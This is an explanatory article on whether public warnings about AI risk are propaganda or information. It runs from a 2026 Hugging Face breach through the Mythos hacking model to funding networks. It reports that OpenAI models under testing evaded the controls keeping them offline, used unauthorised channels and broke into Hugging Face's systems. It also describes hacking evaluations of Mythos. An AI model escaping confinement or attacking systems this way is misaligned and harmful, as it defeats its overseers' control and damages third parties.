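# Public perception of AI risk and the dispute over whether warnings are propaganda or information

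## What the dispute is about

Risk perception is people's judgment of how likely and how bad a danger is, which may differ from the actual risk. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are worried about artificial intelligence (AI), and commentators disagree about why. Some attribute the worry to sound information from people who know the technology. Others blame promotion by the companies that sell it or a campaign by a well-funded movement, and some think people are reacting to what AI has already done. The dispute is several years old, but it reached the White House in September 2026.

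### The events of September 2026

The first event in the chain came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, used unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's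 own. OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the incident, though it brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then added, "This is not a marketing stunt," a line that critics and defenders have argued over since. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and express fear in private; Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking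 claims about superintelligence* has the longer wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, rather than fake. Coxon's reason was that researchers who see the hazard keep working because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and he later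 said that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of misdirected agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* while allowing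 that Amodei's concern may be genuine. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to a proposal that was far too weak.

President Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a run of posts on Truth Social. He called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and himself "the Hoax Buster", and likened the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, a fair question that people who think the warnings are sincere also ask. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu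 (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, traces the theme to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, especially his adviser David Sacks, who attributes the alarm to a funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) expanded the proposal into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still rejected a pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

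### The warnings of 2023

These claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case for extinction by AI at book length in 2014, and two public texts brought it into the news in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Unlike the letter, the statement did not call for any specific action, and it was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind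 and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the letter. Amodei now writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", since the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. On the question of motive, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that the letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

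### What "AI risk" covers

People on every side talk about "AI risk" as if it were one thing, and a good deal of the confusion starts there.

Misuse is deliberate harm done with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In an accident, a system fails or does damage that nobody wanted, and people clean up afterwards. Amodei's list of risks also includes job loss, which he calls serious economic disruption. Social harm is a looser category, in which the British magazine Prospect includes the machine-made "slop" that clogs public information, the theft of creative work, the energy that data centres use, and the power that a society infatuated with AI gives to a few firms. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they can no longer stop or correct it. Extinction means that everybody dies. Existential risk is slightly wider, since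 it also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under a regime that people can never overthrow.

Evidence for one of these dangers may not be evidence for another. A wave of layoffs, for example, is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. The Hugging Face breach falls between an accident and a loss of control, because the models escaped their confinement and attacked outsiders, but Hugging Face caught and contained them. Extrapolating from the breach, Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. Most of the disagreement is about the steps from there to extinction, and Hubinger's post, which gave the most alarming number of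 the month, did not set them out.

Some critics think that extinction, the last danger on the list, draws attention away from the others. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that people who build regulation around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the power already lies. This objection could be right even if extinction were a real possibility. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that wants strict regulation, declines to choose between present and future harms. In a statement in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Greer says that nobody can really trust the "self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous.

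People who dismiss AI risk also lump different dangers together. Trump's first post called both the end of humanity and "all other things bad" a hoax. Read literally, that includes fraud and unemployment, neither of which requires superintelligence.

### Propaganda, information and risk communication

In everyday speech propaganda means lies, usually somebody else's. The scholars who study it have mostly dropped the lies from the definition.

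The American political scientist Harold Lasswell, in his article *The Theory of Political Propaganda* (1927), defined propaganda as "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols", whether or not the message is true. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in *Propaganda* (1962), arguing that modern propaganda works best with accurate facts because audiences catch false ones and stop listening. He held that any deception lies in how the propagandist interprets the facts and in the purpose he conceals. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, in the textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* (1986), define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour to get a response that "furthers the desired intent of the propagandist". They call propaganda "white" when it names its source correctly and is broadly accurate,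 and their stock example is a state broadcaster in peacetime.

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) that propaganda can be true and that the people who spread it can be sincere, though many people assume otherwise. A politician who announces that there are Muslims among us states a fact, but also conveys that his listeners should be afraid. And a person who grew up inside a flawed ideology can believe the propaganda they pass on.

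The working definition of propaganda drawn from this literature is organised messaging designed to bring about a belief or action that serves the sender, whether or not its content is true. Two parts of it matter most here, organisation and service to the sender. One man posting his resignation does not meet the definition unless somebody arranged it, so it matters that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a psychological operation. Amodei's essay is certainly part of an organised effort, since he writes that Anthropic devotes a substantial share of its work to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them, but whether a slower industry would serve Anthropic is debatable. Advertisements for AI clearly meet the definition. Serazio, a professor of communication who has studied more than seventy AI commercials,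 describes firms spending heavily to persuade viewers to let AI organise their book clubs and write their children's fan letters. A presidential campaign of posts in favour of data centres may also meet the definition.

A message is informative to the extent that it gives its audience better grounds for judging what is true. Risk communication is telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and decide what to do. The standard account, the US National Research Council's 1989 report *Improving Risk Communication*, treats it as a two-way exchange that succeeds when people understand the issues better and are satisfied that they know as much as the state of knowledge allows. By that test, a warning can succeed even if the audience does the opposite of what the speaker hoped.

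"Propaganda" describes who organised a message and for whose benefit, while "information" describes what the audience gets from it, so the same text can be both. Evidence that a warning serves Anthropic is worth having, but it does not by itself show that the warning is uninformative.

### Four questions that people run together

Most accusations in this dispute address one of four questions: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether the message helps the audience judge. The accusers then treat their answer to that one question as an answer to all four.

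Coxon's post shows how much the answers can differ. The first question is whether it is true. Its striking claim is that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about what those people believe, and Hubinger's reply supports it, at least for himself and the colleagues he meant by "we". The reply gives less support than most readers probably assumed, because "the end of the decade" is about four years away and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Whether the belief is correct is a separate question. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The linguist Emily Bender objects that the news coverage treats people in the industry as experts, with wide-eyed belief, and puts the industry's critics in a "sceptics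 box".

Coxon very probably believes what he wrote. His financial interests are mixed. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. The companies may benefit from his post whatever he intended. Serazio argues that talk of doom helps sell AI, "intentional or not", because a technology that could end civilisation must also be able to do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio adds that the risk can still be real. So when Coxon denies that his post is a marketing stunt, he is describing his own motives, not the post's effect on share prices.

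Coxon's report helped people judge the risk somewhat. It drew more than 115 million views and described private fear inside the laboratories, which outsiders could not have observed. But they could not check it, because Coxon named nobody, and the most widely shared sentences do not explain how AI would kill anyone.

Trump's posts deserve the same treatment. He may well believe them, but he also has a financial stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, an article hostile to him, reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars of share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects. That does not make him wrong about extinction, any more than Anthropic's share sale makes Amodei wrong. The posts do little to inform readers, who learn nothing about AI from a comparison with the Russia investigation.

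The word "hoax" combines two of the questions. A hoax is a falsehood that somebody has made up, so the charge concerns both whether the claim is true and whether the people making it are honest. When reporters asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, what the president had meant, he mainly addressed whether the claim is true, saying that people hear they are all going to be dead in ten years, and they are not. Hubinger could almost agree, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% also expects that people will probably still be here in ten years.

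## The case that company warnings serve the companies

Calling the warnings a hoax implies that somebody gains from them, and critics have described three ways AI companies might. The warnings may advertise the product, draw attention away from harm it already does, or bring in rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. None of these requires an executive to lie or even notice the benefit. They also work differently enough that evidence for one can count against another.

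### Danger as advertising

Serazio starts from AI companies' need to raise enormous sums before they have shown that they can make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales. To pay that much, investors need to believe that they are buying the most powerful technology in history rather than a slightly better search engine, and a warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is that powerful. A manager who finds extinction far-fetched may still conclude that AI is formidable and that competitors will get it first. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the magazine Undark in 2023 that the practical fear for anyone running a business, an agency or a classroom is of falling behind, and that governments have the same fear about China. Calo called doomsaying "great marketing", although he believes that most of the people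 who signed that year's extinction statement are genuinely worried.

An obvious objection, which critics raise themselves, is that no other industry sells its products by warning that they are dangerous. *The AI Mythos*, Jim Naureckas's (2026) piece for the media watchdog FAIR, quotes the Ringer writer Brian Phillips as saying that the head of Ford does not usually launch a new truck with a round of frightening speeches. Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper about its F-150s bursting into flames. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, invents a salesman for a microwave oven that paralyses its owners, and thinks the warnings are just bad salesmanship.

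The comparison with trucks and microwaves is incomplete, though, because a truck fire is a defect, while much of the danger from AI comes from the ability that customers are paying for. A model that can break into a bank's network can also find the security hole before a thief does. Nuclear power is more like the truck. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which makes sense because nobody expects better electricity from a reactor that might melt down. The advertising argument therefore fits warnings about hacking, automation or superintelligence, but not warnings that chatbots make things up. Smith's objection also holds in part, because telling workers that they will soon be useless is a poor way to sell them AI, whatever their employers think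 of it.

Critics can also help advertise the companies' technology. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what a technology can do but presents the promised benefits as dangers. In Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a programme with Vinsel, the hosts admitted that their own newsroom was often fond of criti-hype.

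Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help it along. A system card is a document that describes a model's training, failures and safety problems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then retold the story almost exactly as OpenAI had published it. The article argues that system cards resemble the side-effect warnings in drug commercials, except that AI companies volunteer them, and that a company would be unlikely to volunteer something so frightening unless doing so helped it. That inference is weak, because an honest company would also volunteer bad news. The omission is better evidence, because a full account would have been just as useful as a safety warning but much less impressive.

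Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report in which Anthropic discussed AI that might improve itself beyond human control, provoked his criticism. He argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or end the species, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others. If they do not believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The companies reply that less careful rivals would carry on without them, an argument Newport has already attributed to his imaginary Ford. But his argument concerns whether the companies behave decently, so even if he is right, it does not follow that the warnings help them sell anything.

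### Future catastrophe and present harm

According to the distraction argument, lawmakers, reporters and the public have limited attention, and if executives can turn it toward a distant catastrophe, they face less pressure to spend money on the harm AI does now, even if nobody has denied that harm. Calo's list of present harms includes errors, bias, surveillance, lost jobs and rising energy use. A company that took them seriously would need to hire staff and spend money that shareholders would rather keep, while addressing a distant catastrophe requires very little yet. Calo predicted in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount to vague white papers, workshops for speculative philosophers and donations to friendly laboratories.

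Nature published an influential version of the complaint in a 2023 editorial. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. They added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes everyone else. For the second point, they cited Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, who said that the industry's open letters draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. AI Now studies the social consequences of AI and has excerpted the editorial, so it and Nature are not quite independent sources here.

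AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* made the case at greater length in 2025. It is mainly about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It argues that warnings about extinction and promises of miracles support the same picture of AI, and together have reduced policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Neither side of that debate helps a city decide whether to let software screen welfare claims. The paper also relies on the claim that current models are shallow and flawed, which was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. The distraction argument does not depend on that claim, because powerful systems can also do harm in the present.

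Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies' warnings with the tobacco industry's response to health research. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking their product to disease. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard corporate defence. Meta and YouTube still use it in court against claims that their products are addictive. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives reach the same end by talking up a harm that has not happened, where the tobacco companies cast doubt on one that was already happening. On this account, the warnings make AI's current harms look small and imply that only the people who built it can control it.

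His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 do not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

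That sequence is good evidence that the extinction warnings reached Brussels, but much weaker evidence of their effect there. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on present uses such as hiring and policing, and its negotiators had added duties for developers of the most powerful models, so the warnings may have led to more regulation rather than less. Kayser-Bril also stresses that no executive who signed the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium then observed one. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of the leading laboratories had not signed. Kayser-Bril does not claim that AI executives planned the warnings together, as tobacco executives planned their campaign at the Plaza Hotel. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. AlgorithmWatch and AI Now also have a stake in the dispute, because both work on present harms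 and compete for funding and press coverage with groups focused on extinction.

### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern. In the AI version, a company frightens lawmakers, who then turn for advice to experts, many of whom work for the company. The resulting law requires tests, audits and compliance staff, which cost roughly the same whoever builds the model. If compliance costs ten million dollars a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay, but a start-up with five million in revenue would go out of business. Start-ups then leave the market or never enter it, and the company that gave the warning has fewer rivals.

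In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people must master their fears to tame, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks also blamed the company for most of the state legislation that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal, and Reid Hoffman, whose firm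 has invested in Anthropic, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Sacks's position is milder than the slogan. A sympathetic article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying on his podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries, but that companies were hyping them beyond the evidence. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a body to test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval.

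The objection to a queue that delays every new model seems to be two complaints, one about slowness and one about regulatory capture. The delay hurts Anthropic as well as its rivals, so it supports the complaint about capture only if large companies can withstand the wait and small ones cannot. Anthropic answers that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers. Such an exemption removes the disadvantage on which the capture argument depends, at least for start-ups below the threshold, though a challenger that grew past it would still bear the full cost. When Amodei published his outline for legislation in November 2026, Sacks replied that Amodei's lobbyists had been asking for something quite different from what Amodei wrote. That would be the best evidence for the charge of capture, but Freedom Bunker gives no example of the lobbying Sacks meant.

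In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen applied an older phrase, "Baptists and Bootleggers", to AI regulation. The firm backs AI start-ups, so it has its own reason to dislike such rules. The phrase refers to Prohibition, when preachers campaigned against alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban. Applied to AI, the phrase means that sincere believers argue for regulation and companies benefit from it. Andreessen added that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, because both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits, a caution that many people who repeat the phrase leave out.

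People who make these three charges want different policies. Sacks and Andreessen want lighter regulation. AI Now and AlgorithmWatch want much stricter rules on what AI companies already do, and Newport wants the companies to explain and price their products like any other business. They also disagree about the effect of doomsday talk. Nature's editors thought it weakens the case for regulation, while Sacks thought it had set off a frenzy of regulation.

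Both could be right if the warnings favour a particular kind of rule. The technology writer Karl Bode thinks they do. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, he says executives want to write the regulation themselves, and that it would permit surveillance and environmental damage while hindering smaller and foreign competitors. Anyone can check this claim by reading the bills the companies support.

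### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model and released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern about malicious use, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

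Critics now treat this as the first use of a tactic the industry has repeated. Phillips, in the passage that Naureckas quotes, writes that the industry has pulled the "too dangerous to release" move before. OpenAI's announcement did not use that phrase, but it is easy to read as promotion. In it, OpenAI claimed record scores on several tests, praised the "unprecedented quality" of the model's samples, and ended by telling readers excited about the work that it was hiring. Outsiders could not check the full model because they did not have it. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

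Other details fit the promotional reading less well. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-2 repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar subjects. OpenAI also said that other researchers could reproduce the work. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

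OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, in May and August, and the full model in November. It reported no malicious use of the versions already public, and the harm it had feared had not appeared by then. The original concern still had some basis, because GPT-2 could write convincing text. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples.

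OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is ambiguous evidence that companies use warnings as advertising. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product on sale, but it wanted recruits and would soon want investors. It set up a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July. The warning is very weak evidence of distraction or regulatory capture. It was about disinformation, one of the present harms that critics want people to discuss, and OpenAI asked governments only to monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

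### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 is a harder case because it included prices for the model it warned about. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft had already leaked, and that it predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could cope with. Anthropic then said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release and would go instead to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

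Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, with more than 40 other organisations also taking part. It gives the price as $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

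The situation was close to ideal for marketing. The product was scarce because it worked too well, and some of the largest companies in the world were using it. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic put another model, Fable 5, on general sale at $10 and $50, and kept Mythos 5 for organisations it had approved. The restricted line has since become cheaper as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 and $40 for vetted users.

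Yet a company that sincerely believed it had built a dangerous hacking tool might also keep it from the public and give defenders a head start, probably choosing those whose software most people use. The credits also mean that early partners paid little or nothing at first. The company may have offered them out of generosity or to win large customers, and the announcement doesn't show which.

Sceptics therefore disputed the claim about capability. In the BBC's "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them" (28 April), Emily Bender described the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her remarks more fully, including her argument that the companies talk about a machine that might destroy humanity to distract people from environmental destruction and exploited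 labour.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said that many smaller models were just as capable. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that the test had switched off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program and that a real attacker would have to defeat. A security blogger complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that Anthropic had advertised "thousands" of previously unknown flaws, while its 244-page system card gave neither a count of them nor a rate of false alarms. This last complaint is the hardest to answer because it concerns what readers could verify when the model was announced. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that AI companies often warn about models that nobody outside has seen. That may be a good reason for the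 companies to speak up, but the public has little besides their word to judge the warnings by.

Outside tests later supported much of the claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested AI models for hacking skills since 2023. In one set of exercises, models had to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

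The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-protected system.

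Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building a working attack on it, two skills that the argument had mixed up. Epoch, a research institute that has taken money from OpenAI for a mathematics benchmark, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured attack-building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It also found that people who thought Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from an early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received.

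The sceptics had a stronger case on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools the project already had.

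The claim "mostly marketing hype" was therefore wrong about Mythos's ability to build attacks and at least arguable about its ability to find flaws. The tests don't refute Serazio's argument, because he never said that the product was weak. An accurate warning about a strong product may advertise it better than an exaggerated one, particularly once a government has confirmed part of it. The tests also don't support using Mythos as evidence about extinction, because they measured how well a model attacks computers when a person tells it to.

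### What each mechanism predicts

If warnings are advertising, companies should warn about abilities that customers want and say little about failings that only make the product look bad. They should also warn most around launches and fundraising, although that is a poor test by itself, since a sincere company would also speak up when a dangerous model was ready. A better test is whether companies keep warning when it costs them money, since a company that was only advertising would stop or soften its warnings once customers, recruits or investors backed away. People who hear that AI might kill them should also rate it as more capable and be keener to buy it or invest in it. If they want less to do with it instead, Smith is right about the sales pitch.

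If the warnings serve to distract from immediate problems, executives should talk about remote catastrophe most when lawmakers are close to acting on one of those problems. Their companies should lobby against rules on copyright, privacy, bias or energy while signing statements about extinction, and they should prefer voluntary promises to law. People who read about extinction should then care less about present harms. Researchers have tested this last prediction by experiment.

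The capture argument assumes that companies want binding law, which conflicts with the distraction argument. A company that fights every mandatory rule may be using its warnings to distract people, but it is not seeking regulatory capture. If a company is seeking capture, its lobbying record should show that it supports licences, audits and other requirements with fixed costs, and that it opposes both exemptions for small developers and rules that apply only to firms of its own size. Its warnings would be aimed mainly at a few hundred legislators, in the hope that they will ask the company to help write the bill.

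## The case that a funded movement manufactures the fear

David Sacks blames a funded movement as well as the companies. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent about $1 billion teaching Americans to distrust AI. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that the money came largely from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Some of them have concluded that preventing human extinction comes first. Sacks called their grants "propaganda money". He and his co-hosts on All-In, a podcast by technology investors, later made the stronger charge of a "psyop", which requires somebody to plan it as well as somebody to pay for it.

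Sacks took his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In 2023, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she described "Panic-as-a-Business". She wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman uses apocalyptic talk to sell an actual product, whereas some campaigners sell only the panic. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she described a "top-down movement" that depends on a few billionaires. The main ones are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud. Weiss-Blatt is a party to the dispute, since she thinks the extinction argument has no evidence and compares its believers to a doomsday cult. But some of Trump's opponents share the suspicion, including the liberal site Talking Points Memo in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential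 Risk Scare?*

### How one opinion could look like many

A few donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction pay for research institutes, fellowships and university groups. The people who work there become the experts, since hardly anybody else studies the question full time. Reporters call them for comment, and some of those reporters hold fellowships that the same donors help to fund. Legislators read the coverage, invite the experts to testify and hire staff who came up through the same programmes. A voter then hears the same worry from a professor, a journalist, a think-tank analyst and a senator, and takes these as four independent opinions, though they may all trace back to the same donors.

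A good part of this is true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this created a pipeline of people into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the hostile newsletter Dossier, points to the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters to cover AI inside large newsrooms and gets a significant part of its money from Moskovitz's grantmaker.

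*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, describes a "reinforcing system" in which fear creates demand for evaluators, whose alarming findings create more fear. The foundation is a partisan group that sees AI safety as the successor to the policing of speech on social media.

Such a network could lead a reader to overestimate how much evidence a set of warnings provides. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten warnings reached independently would have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to convince almost anybody. If ten people repeat one person's warning, the ratio is still 2. Real experts fall somewhere between these two cases and, according to the network argument, much nearer to 2 than the public supposes.

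Shared funding is a poor guide to whether two sources provide independent evidence. Two laboratories with grants from the same foundation supply two pieces of evidence if they run separate experiments, while two strangers whose views both come only from Bostrom's book supply about one. Funding mostly selects for existing views. A foundation that worries about extinction funds people who already worry about it, so a poll of its grantees reflects whom it chose to fund.

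Weiss-Blatt's argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who relies on the number of signatures, but a much weaker one to Geoffrey Hinton, who made his career at universities and at Google, or to the British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It also doesn't explain why Sacks fears losing control of AI, since effective altruists presumably didn't pay him to. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he says his "biggest worry" is that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein".

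### What the totals count

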